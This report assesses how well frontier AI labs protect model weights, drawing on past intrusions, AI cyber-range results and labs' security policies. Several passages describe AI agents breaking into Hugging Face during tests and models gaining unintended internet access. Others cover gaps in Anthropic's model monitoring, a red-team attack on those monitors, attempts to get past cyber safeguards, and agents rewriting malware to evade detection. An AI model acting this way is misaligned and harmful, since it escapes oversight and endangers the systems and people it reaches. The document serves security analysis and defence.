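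Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how Storm-0558 got the key, and by March 2024 it still didn't know. In 2021 the group had entered Microsoft's corporate network through the computer of an engineer at a company Microsoft had recently bought. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence.

Much of this fits the definition of a state attacker. The group used an unknown flaw, had been active since about 2000, and may have got in through a newly acquired company. Security researchers link it to break-ins at Google in 2009 and at the security company RSA in 2011, where hackers stole other secret keys used for signing in. Microsoft found no evidence of an insider.

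But the group also benefited from ordinary neglect. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing keys of this kind after one replacement caused an outage. It also had no system to warn staff that an old key was still active. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

Companies that host AI weights depend on signing keys too. Someone who can forge tokens can bypass a lab's passwords and hardware keys, and might also avoid two-party approval, which normally happens before the system issues a token. A lab can limit the damage by encrypting its weights with a key that the cloud company's sign-in system can't release.

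Microsoft, which stores OpenAI's training files, was confident that Storm-0558 had reached only email. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the key could also have opened other applications that accepted it, but nobody has shown that these included storage for AI weights.

Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started earlier than the records showed. If a thief took a year to copy a model, a lab with 30-day logs would have records of only the last month.

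### The Russian intrusion into Microsoft's email

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been reading its corporate email since late November. According to Microsoft, the group guessed the password of an old test account that had no multifactor authentication. It used the account's permissions to reach a small share of staff mailboxes, including those of senior executives and security staff. At first the group was looking for what Microsoft knew about it.

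Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January, about seven weeks after it began. In March the company said the group had found secrets in the stolen emails and was using them to try to gain further access. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which did not investigate this case, noted that the hackers had also reached source code and internal systems.

A hobbyist could have guessed that password, but the group's persistence afterwards was more typical of a state than of a criminal, who would probably have looked for an easier target. Microsoft reported that some of the group's attacks, including password guessing, increased as much as tenfold in February, after the company had disclosed the intrusion.

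Microsoft found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the systems it runs for customers, and neither Microsoft nor the board reported any theft of AI weights. The main lesson for a lab is how the intrusion spread from a forgotten test account to executives' email, which contained secrets that gave access to other systems. Even a lab that guards its weights well could give an attacker a way in if an engineer had once emailed a password.

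### The intrusion at OpenAI, 2023

In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology, and copied details from it. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about a hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

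Outsiders can't check that belief. OpenAI may have missed a spy, and the authorities had no chance to correct such a mistake. Even if the belief was right, one person without a state's resources could read a leading lab's internal research discussions. The public learned about the intrusion from journalists more than a year later, which is another reason not to treat a lab's silence as strong evidence that it hasn't been breached.

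### An AI attack on a hardened network

People carried out all of these intrusions. RAND's scale of attackers, from OC1 to OC5, gives higher categories more specialists, time and money, which assumes that skilled people are scarce. AI models that can break into networks by themselves weaken that assumption.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike an easier network that Mythos Preview had beaten in April (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

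The simulated company does sensitive research and keeps its research systems separate from its office and management systems. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Their goal was to take control of the Windows machines in the research part.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
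| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models did original security research during the attack, testing ideas and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier tests.

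The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100 percent. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. However, the older model failed repeatedly, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference between them.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The machines had automatic protection but no human or AI security team to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest fixes. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models more access than AISI intended, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines.

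Real companies' networks are usually larger and rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy didn't include. But AISI thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could make the models more effective.

The cost of $168 per run therefore does not mean that anyone can break into a lab for that amount. If a real lab were hard enough that only one run in 100 succeeded, a success would cost about $16,800 on average, which is more than an OC2 attacker's budget but far below the $1 million of OC3. At that cost, the attacker's budget would matter less than whether the lab's security team noticed any of the 99 failed runs.

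Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, about two to four times the older Sol's rates. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, so the best state teams may still be able to do things that GPT-6 Astra can't.

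Safeguards are also a real obstacle for ordinary criminals. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. But a 15-hour attack needs far more than one answer, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to those it considers risky.

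None of this would restrain a state that had stolen the model's weights, and that state could use the model to attack another lab. The models' hacking skills therefore make theft easier and give states more reason to attempt it.

### What attackers already do with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. In several cases, one person or a small group targeted many victims in campaigns that would have needed a team of specialists a year earlier.

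One attacker, a lone activist, used stolen API keys to target European political parties. Another operation, run partly by undergraduates at a Chinese university, used AI agents to search for flaws around the clock. It found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

Criminals used AI mainly to work faster. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. At another company they took more than a terabyte of data, which is more than half the size of the 2 TB example model, so these groups can already move data on the scale of a model's weights.

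A state probably ran the most elaborate operation. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, the group that had read Microsoft's email. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Security products normally recognise and block known malware, so hackers have to spend time writing new versions. In this operation, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. People still chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions.

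These cases are good evidence that AI saves attackers labour, but weaker evidence that individuals have become equal to states. Anthropic selected its most notable cases and can observe only the misuse of its own models. The students found only "possible" zero-days, and the Russian group presumably had state resources before it used AI. The victims were mainly governments, drone makers and ordinary companies, so the attacks did not test defences like those at SL3 or above.

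Almost all of the misuse involved Anthropic's weaker models. The only case involving its Fable or Mythos classes was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The report is therefore better evidence of what attackers could do with widely available AI than of what the strongest models would allow.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face stores private models and datasets as well as public ones. In July 2026 it discovered that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run the attacker's code. Over a weekend, the agents collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters.

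Hugging Face didn't know at first which model was responsible for the intrusion. It came from OpenAI models undergoing tests, not from a spy agency or a gang. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

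The agents that broke into Hugging Face accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets, and it found no tampering in the software it distributes. When it first announced the breach, it was still investigating whether they had reached customer or partner data. It did not report any theft of model weights, but an intruder with the right credentials could seriously threaten a company that stores private models.

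AI also helped find the intruder. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security records, and this system connected several warning signs of the attack. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to do this with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. A leading lab can avoid this problem by using its own models with suitable permissions, but its smaller suppliers may not have a model ready when they need one.

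Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### Does the scale of attackers still hold?

RAND's categories group people, time and money together. AI can replace some of the people without providing everything else a state has.

| State advantage | Storm-0558 at Microsoft | Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | Can AI give it to a criminal? |
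|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws | Used one | None reported | Increasingly |
| Time | Active since about 2000 | Kept attacking after exposure | Partly |
| Human agents | None found | None reported | No |
| Access through suppliers | Possibly, through a newly bought company | None reported | Only by hacking the supplier |
| Legal power | Not needed | Not needed | No |

Attackers without a state's resources can now match part of a state's patience by running AI agents continuously. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and speed, one agent costs about $11 an hour, or roughly $96,000 a year, so an OC3 attacker with a $1 million budget could run ten for a year. But a state can also leave an intrusion unused for years until it needs the access, which a criminal who has to earn money is unlikely to do.

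The OC scale still works fairly well for attacks that depend on human agents, buildings or legal power, but it has become less reliable for hacking. A gang might have OC4 skills at finding security flaws but no way to place a spy in a lab. Defenders would do better to assess what an attacker can do with each method than to give the attacker one overall rank.

Even a leading state can run only a few OC5 operations a year. If this is partly because skilled hackers are scarce, AI agents could let it attack more targets at once. A lab that had counted on being too low a priority might then become a target.

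It is also harder to tell who is behind an attack. Investigators used to treat advanced techniques as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic warned that this is no longer reliable. In 2023, OpenAI concluded that a private individual had entered its forum. That conclusion would be harder to reach today from the hacker's methods alone.

### Which side gains first

Defenders can use the same AI tools to find flaws that need fixing. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional committee that AI systems had been finding unknown flaws in widely used software since 2024. By the summer of 2025, Google's Big Sleep system had found about 20. Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes that give selected defenders access to advanced models. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include both labs, so he represents companies that benefit from this view.

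Defenders have made progress. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, fixed more than a thousand in one month. At the time, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

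Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacking agent can easily tell whether it has broken in, but a defending agent often can't tell whether its action worked. Its mistakes also do more harm, since a bad fix can shut down the system it was meant to protect, whereas an attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again. Companies therefore want a person to approve many defensive actions, which slows the defence.

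Later evidence partly supports Chismon. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were working faster and more cheaply, partly because of capable open models, but they exploited no new weaknesses. Some of the rise may also come from attackers who would have struck anyway and have switched to AI tools.

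The AISI result a week later points to a more serious problem, because the models in that test went beyond familiar weaknesses. The NCSC responded to it. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress changes the risks for every organisation. Attackers without access to such models can't yet do the same, but open models have been only some months behind the leading ones.

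On this evidence, attackers have made their first gains against organisations with weak security. A frontier lab is in a better position because it has the strongest models before anyone else, can use them to search its own code for flaws, and can pay people to fix them. Its suppliers mostly lack these advantages, and the Mercor breach showed how a weakness in one supplier's software can spread to others.

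Even a lab that searches its own code well will probably miss something. If its systems have 40 serious flaws and its model has a 97 percent chance of finding each one in time, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one remains. An attacker using the same model would probably miss many of the same flaws, so the search should protect best against criminals with similar tools, and less well against a state whose own researchers look in different places.

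A lab can also reduce the delay that worries Chismon by automating the actions that are easiest to reverse. An AI system could cut off a research server's outside connection as soon as it detects suspicious activity, because staff can restore the connection in minutes and customers wouldn't notice. Shutting down a public service affects millions of people, so a lab is more likely to want a person to make that decision.

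## How ready the leading labs are

A lab's readiness is the level of attacker it would probably stop today. That level can be well below the one the lab plans to reach, and it depends on the least protected copy of the weights.

The public evidence suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI would stop most criminals but not a state that made targeting the labs a priority. There is much less evidence about the other labs.

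### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about readiness comes in four kinds:

- A promise names the attackers a lab intends to stop. It shows what the lab is aiming for, but not whether it has succeeded.
- A list of controls describes the measures a lab has taken. Readers can notice what is missing, but can't see how well each measure works or how often staff are allowed to skip it.
- In an outside review, people from another organisation examine the measures. The value of the review depends on what they could see and whether they were free to criticise.
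- In a test by hired attackers, often called a penetration test or red-teaming, skilled people try to break in. This is the most direct evidence.

One good test result can't settle whether a lab's security is strong. As an invented example, suppose a team of hired attackers would reach the weights at 80 percent of weak labs and 30 percent of strong ones. If a lab seemed equally likely to be weak or strong before the test, and the team fails to reach the weights, the chance that the lab is strong rises from 50 to about 78 percent, which leaves about a 22 percent chance that it is weak.

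Labs publish many promises about security but very few test results. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a failed defence would help future attackers.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published the most about its defences. It put its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote the standard itself, though the name resembles RAND's SL3.

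Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to stop criminals, terrorists, activists, corporate spies, and employees who have no access to the systems that process weights. It also covers state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that target Anthropic specifically or the roughly ten non-state groups that have a state's resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

Anthropic left these groups out because it expected the model to add little to the harm they could already do. It was concerned about people with basic scientific training using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and states already have trained scientists. This argument is weaker for Mythos Preview, because the model's hacking abilities could be useful to states too.

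Anthropic added more than 100 controls to meet the standard. It expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security, and had 5.2 percent when the standard took effect. Cloud companies that host its models must apply equivalent controls.

Outside auditors had checked Anthropic against general standards such as ISO 27001. Meeting these mainly shows that a company manages security in an organised way. Other outside experts had reviewed the first design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also hires penetration testers, but doesn't state in its account of the ASL-3 standard how far they got.

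One of Anthropic's remaining tasks was "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception lets a person or program skip a control, often because the control would break something useful. Some systems can therefore remain unprotected even when the list of controls looks complete.

The standard doesn't apply to every model either. In February 2026, Anthropic kept less capable models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, under the lighter ASL-2 protections.

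### What the ten controls would stop

The February report lists ten notable controls for protecting weights. The table's last column is a judgement about an engineer who already has permission to work on the systems that hold the weights.

| Control | What it makes harder | Would it hinder the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying terabytes quickly | Yes |
| Approval by a second employee | Using one stolen account | Yes |
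| Only approved software on staff devices | Running malware | Little |
| Hardware keys for signing in | Using a stolen password | No |
| Only approved devices | Signing in from another computer | No |
| Limits on where weights can be saved | Moving weights to outside storage | Yes |
| Hourly sign-in for powerful cloud accounts | Using a stolen session for long | No |
| Separate networks | Spreading from a less sensitive system | Little |
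| Central monitoring | Going unnoticed | Yes |
| Only approved network locations | Using a stolen token from elsewhere | No |

Six of the ten controls mainly keep outsiders out. The engineer already has a hardware key, an approved laptop and a place on the right network, so only the other four are obstacles. This helps explain why Anthropic excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines by their access. The dispute over cloud staff also centres on the wording of that definition.

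A state with new zero-days can attack the software that enforces a control, so even a well-chosen control may fail because of a flaw nobody at the lab knows about.

The August 2026 report has the same ten controls. According to rud.is, Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. The statement is strong evidence about Anthropic, which knows its own systems and has little to gain from understating its security, but weaker evidence about other labs, whose systems Anthropic can't inspect.

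Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. Labs are adding computing power from providers whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps skilled attackers. And as labs make it harder to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The defences also have to work against Anthropic's own models. In the August report, Anthropic lists weight security among its "blocking interventions" for AI used inside the company, along with sandboxes and checks on code.

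An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the tools Anthropic uses to monitor its models. According to rud.is, the tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. This is probably the closest thing to a published attack test of a frontier lab's internal defences, but it covered only the monitoring of AI agents and not the route a human thief would take to the weights.

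The monitoring had large gaps. Anthropic checked only 0.2 percent of some internal traffic in which models use tools, and that summer's cyber incidents happened in this traffic. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during the tests. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records. Nobody stole weights in those incidents, but they count against the assumption that Anthropic would quickly notice something unexpected.

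### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic's promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and has revised many times.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to describe the result that measures should achieve instead of prescribing particular measures. With the revision, it published a non-binding plan for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) that included research tools that work without direct access to weights, regular sweeps for listening devices, and fake weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder accessed them.

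On 14 May 2025, about a week before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affect the risk. It also thought that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by using a stolen one.

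That argument may well be right about weapons made by amateurs. But Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it, which makes its promise less useful to outsiders.

The largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came in February 2026, with version 3.0. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other labs did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps this separation.

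| | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help amateurs make known weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Models that can replace rare experts in designing new weapons | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Models that can automate AI research | Ambitious security research, and close monitoring of AI development | Roughly RAND SL4, plus protection against insiders with the most access |

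The recommendation for automated research is that labs make sure even the chief executive can't misuse a model to cause a catastrophe, and that they protect against teams backed by top-tier states. On RAND's scale, though, those states' top-priority operations belong to OC5, the category SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic leaves the required security level somewhat open by tying it to the strongest plausible attackers outside a trustworthy safety regime.

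Anthropic defends the split by arguing that if a careful lab stopped work until it had SL4 while its rivals carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic has promised to delay its own work in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't yet make a strong case that they are safe.

The drawback is that nobody can now hold Anthropic to SL4 when its models reach these thresholds. thezvi takes such documents "seriously" but no longer "literally". He expects labs to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that a threshold misses. If he is right, the policy gives a fair idea of how Anthropic thinks but is not a reliable way to predict what it will do in a particular case.

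### Anthropic's security timetable

The new policy also requires a public list of goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its main security goal is to make "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The public version leaves out details that could help attackers.

One of two smaller, more ambitious projects is a trial of research under extreme security, on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the trial's first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader improvements. By October, the company had built a prototype and used it mostly to measure how much the restrictions slow researchers down. It hadn't added physical security to match the restrictions, but it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

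The other project checks that a model's answers come from the intended weights, which could reveal tampering. Anthropic now digitally signs all its internal token traffic, and this has caught one rare, harmless fault.

In October 2026 Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. This gives it control over security it previously left to cloud companies, but it has to learn a job those companies have done for years.

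Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends roughly SL4 for the industry at that point, but its own main security goal is due months later and doesn't promise SL4.

### What the other labs have promised

By December 2025, twenty companies had agreed to publish policies on the risks of frontier AI, and twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table uses the 2025 versions of these policies for every lab except Anthropic, and some may have changed since.

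| Lab | Stated security target | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers | Excludes insiders with the most access and states that target it |
| OpenAI | Its own standards for "High" and "Critical" models | Doesn't use RAND's levels |
| Google DeepMind | RAND SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do | The levels are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Microsoft | Cybercriminals and insiders, for high-risk models | Protection for the most dangerous models needs more work |
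| Amazon | The defences of its cloud business, extended to models | Names no RAND level |
| Meta | Whatever is technically feasible and commercially practicable, for the most dangerous models | Meta decides what is practicable |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | Gives no supporting evidence |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No policy among the twelve | – |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how much harm they could do and requires stronger safeguards for the more dangerous ones. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes newer measures that OpenAI introduced after a research model gained limited internet access in September. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test whether they can get out, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

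These measures are meant mainly to guard against OpenAI's own models. Cutting the internet connection also hinders a human thief, but halting a model quickly doesn't protect a file that someone has already copied.

Google DeepMind makes the more modest claim that its security is at SL2. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* finds this entirely credible, but considers SL2 too low for models that could help someone make a weapon. Google has dealt with state hackers since at least 2009, so its defences may be better than SL2. But it took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, which is evidence against this, at least for its defences against insiders.

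xAI claims to stop motivated attackers who don't work for a state, which is close to what Anthropic claims. The difference is in the support. Anthropic has published its controls and some of their weaknesses, while xAI simply asserts the result, and the same essay considers it very implausible. If xAI's allegations against its former engineer are true, an employee was able to take its code, which also makes the claim harder to believe.

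Microsoft and Amazon have long experience of running secure data centres, and their record includes evidence both for and against their readiness. NCC Group's review supports Amazon's claim that its staff can't log in and read customers' data. Russian and Chinese state hackers have read email on Microsoft's systems. Neither fact shows how well these companies guard their own frontier models.

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so the remaining security problem for those models is tampering rather than theft. Their unreleased models and training data still need protection. DeepSeek left a database open in 2025, which is a bad sign, but one mistake by a fast-growing company isn't enough to judge how ready it is almost two years later.

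Five of these labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a security goal that covers insiders. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders seems to conflict with the code but doesn't prove a violation, because Anthropic uses other documents where the law requires more than its own policy. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025.

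### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two people familiar with the matter put both labs at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) repeated the story but put both labs "below" SL3 rather than "at or just below" it. The second wording is more likely the original, since *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) also uses it. The difference matters because a lab at SL3 should stop a well-funded criminal gang, while a lab below it might not.

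Anthropic replied that RAND had worked without access to its systems. If so, any RAND assessment would have had to rely on interviews and documents, and could have missed both good and bad defences. But the reply doesn't show that Anthropic could stop a state, and Anthropic says in its own reports that it can't.

The rating also fits Anthropic's published standard, which falls somewhat short of SL3. RAND places insiders in OC3, so a system at SL3 has to stop them. Anthropic's standard covers most of the other attackers in OC3 but leaves out the insiders with the most access.

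The report adds more about OpenAI, because OpenAI has published less about which attackers it can stop. These additions are also harder to check. Neither the accounts nor the rating shows which systems the reviewers examined, and RAND defined its security levels for systems, not whole companies.

Experts who commented included Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, and Brianna Rosen, who studies AI and national security. In Mehta's summary, the experts called for stronger safeguards, more government oversight and more investment. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) added that stronger security could be very costly for the companies. These comments are about how to respond to the rating and are not evidence that it is correct.

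### Which judgements are independent

Several sources agree that the leading labs aren't ready for states, but fewer of them are independent than it seems.

| Source | What it judges | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Its own defences | Inside knowledge |
| Financial Times | Security of OpenAI and Anthropic | Security reviews and two people familiar with the matter |
| Faisal, EconoTimes, Mehta, ynet | The same | The Financial Times |
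| METR's review of the February report | Risks from automated AI research | An outside reading of that section |
| Scoring of twelve safety frameworks | The quality of written policies | Published documents |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Many aspects of company safety | Public information and companies' answers |
| International AI Safety Report | The state of research on AI risks | Published research |

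Only the first two bear directly on whether a lab could stop a state attacker. They probably aren't fully independent, because reviewers may have read Anthropic's reports or spoken to its staff. The press reports add nothing to the Financial Times's reporting.

METR (2026) gave Anthropic a serious outside review, but it covered only the February report's section on automated research, not the appendix on weight security. Saying that "METR reviewed the report" could therefore easily mislead readers.

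*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies with good practice in risk management. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that copied the best parts of all twelve policies would score 54 percent. The paper also found that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

A lab with good security can score low if it describes its protections poorly, and the reverse is also possible. The Future of Life Institute's index is similarly limited as evidence about weight security, since it grades companies on a wide range of topics. A lab could earn a better grade by publishing more without improving its defences.

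The International AI Safety Report doesn't grade individual labs, and the lack of confirmed thefts that it reports is weak evidence of readiness.

Anthropic's admissions and the reported rating together are fairly good evidence that Anthropic would stop most OC2 attackers and many OC3 attackers, but not a determined OC4 operation. The evidence for putting OpenAI in the same range comes largely from two unnamed people. Any judgement of Google has to rest mostly on its own claim and its long record. The evidence on Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba is too limited for a useful estimate.

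### Could evaluators inside the labs check?

Outsiders who now work inside the labs could provide better evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced arrangements with METR and three other organisations.

It is unclear whether any of the four organisations is allowed to examine weight security. Anthropic describes its arrangement as deeper access to "models and internal information", which may or may not include security records. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on what access such evaluators need. OpenAI's evaluators each work within an agreed scope. All four are known mainly for testing or studying AI models, which takes different skills from breaking into a data centre.

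Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers would see every section, including the one on weight security, with redactions only for legal reasons, and would publish their comments.

The rule has two weaknesses. It requires no review until a model crosses that threshold, and although reviewers should have experience testing models for dangerous abilities and behavior, the policy doesn't mention network or physical security. Anthropic could still bring in security specialists, because it can divide the work among reviewers with different expertise.

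Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also ask for a review at any time. It had not asked for one for the August report, as thezvi points out.

A lab could publish useful test results without revealing its weaknesses. It would need to state who ran the test, what access the testers started with, how long they had, whether they reached any copy of the weights, and how soon the security team noticed. If ten experienced professionals with an ordinary employee's account tried for three months to reach the weights and failed, that result would be better evidence of the lab's defenses against OC3 attackers than a list of controls, and a thief would learn almost nothing from it.

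## Is protection against states achievable and worth its cost?

People who agree that the leading labs couldn't stop a determined state still disagree about how much to spend on changing that. The case for state-proof security, which roughly means RAND's SL5, depends on four claims:

- A rival state that stole a model's weights would gain most of the model's value.
- Protecting the weights helps even though the state has other ways to copy the model or the research behind it.
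- Labs can reach SL5 before they need it.
- The benefits are greater than the costs.

The case holds only if all four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a 75 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole case about a 32 percent chance.

### What a rival state would gain from the weights

Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that trillions of dollars of American investment won't matter if China can steal the weights or the key research ideas. Gekker and colleagues argue more cautiously that theft could erase years of technological advantage, and that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the modified model widely.

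Critics reply that a stolen file is useless without chips and software. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running Kimi K3. This requirement would be a serious obstacle for a criminal gang but a small one for a large state, which could run 1,000 such systems on 64,000 chips. Its engineers would also have to adapt their software to the stolen model, but that is much easier than training one.

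A shortage of chips would still limit how widely a state could use a stolen model. Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and data it needs to develop a competitive frontier model. A state that stole a model would skip most of that development, so his point about chips applies more to running the model. A state with few spare chips could use the model for a hacking campaign, but it couldn't run as many automated AI researchers as a leading American lab.

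Another objection is that the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a state that steals a model gets it only months before it could download something similar for free.

Defenders of strong security answer that the newest abilities could matter a great deal in that time. In 2026, models went from beating an easier AISI test network to beating AISI's hardest one in only eight months. Meserole notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of finding and exploiting software flaws.

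The advantage may be smaller than test scores suggest, though. Axios points out that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos, and the security company Aisle claims that its own AI system does better. A state with skilled hackers would therefore gain less from a stolen model than a gang would.

The argument is stronger for AI research. Thiergart expects progress to "snowball" once models do much of the research, because each model would help build a better one. If AI tripled the speed of research, a six-month lead would equal 18 months of progress at the old speed. Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much, but a thief who took the weights after such a speedup would also have the means to build the next model.

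The months also matter because a thief could misuse the model in that time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage labs to release models safely. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model too, so the added danger comes from what the stolen model can do that open models can't yet.

The claim is therefore convincing for a model that can automate AI research, if the thief has plenty of chips, but much less so for an ordinary model that an open model will match within six months.

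### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of a model without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Labs routinely distill their own models, but American labs forbid rivals from distilling them.

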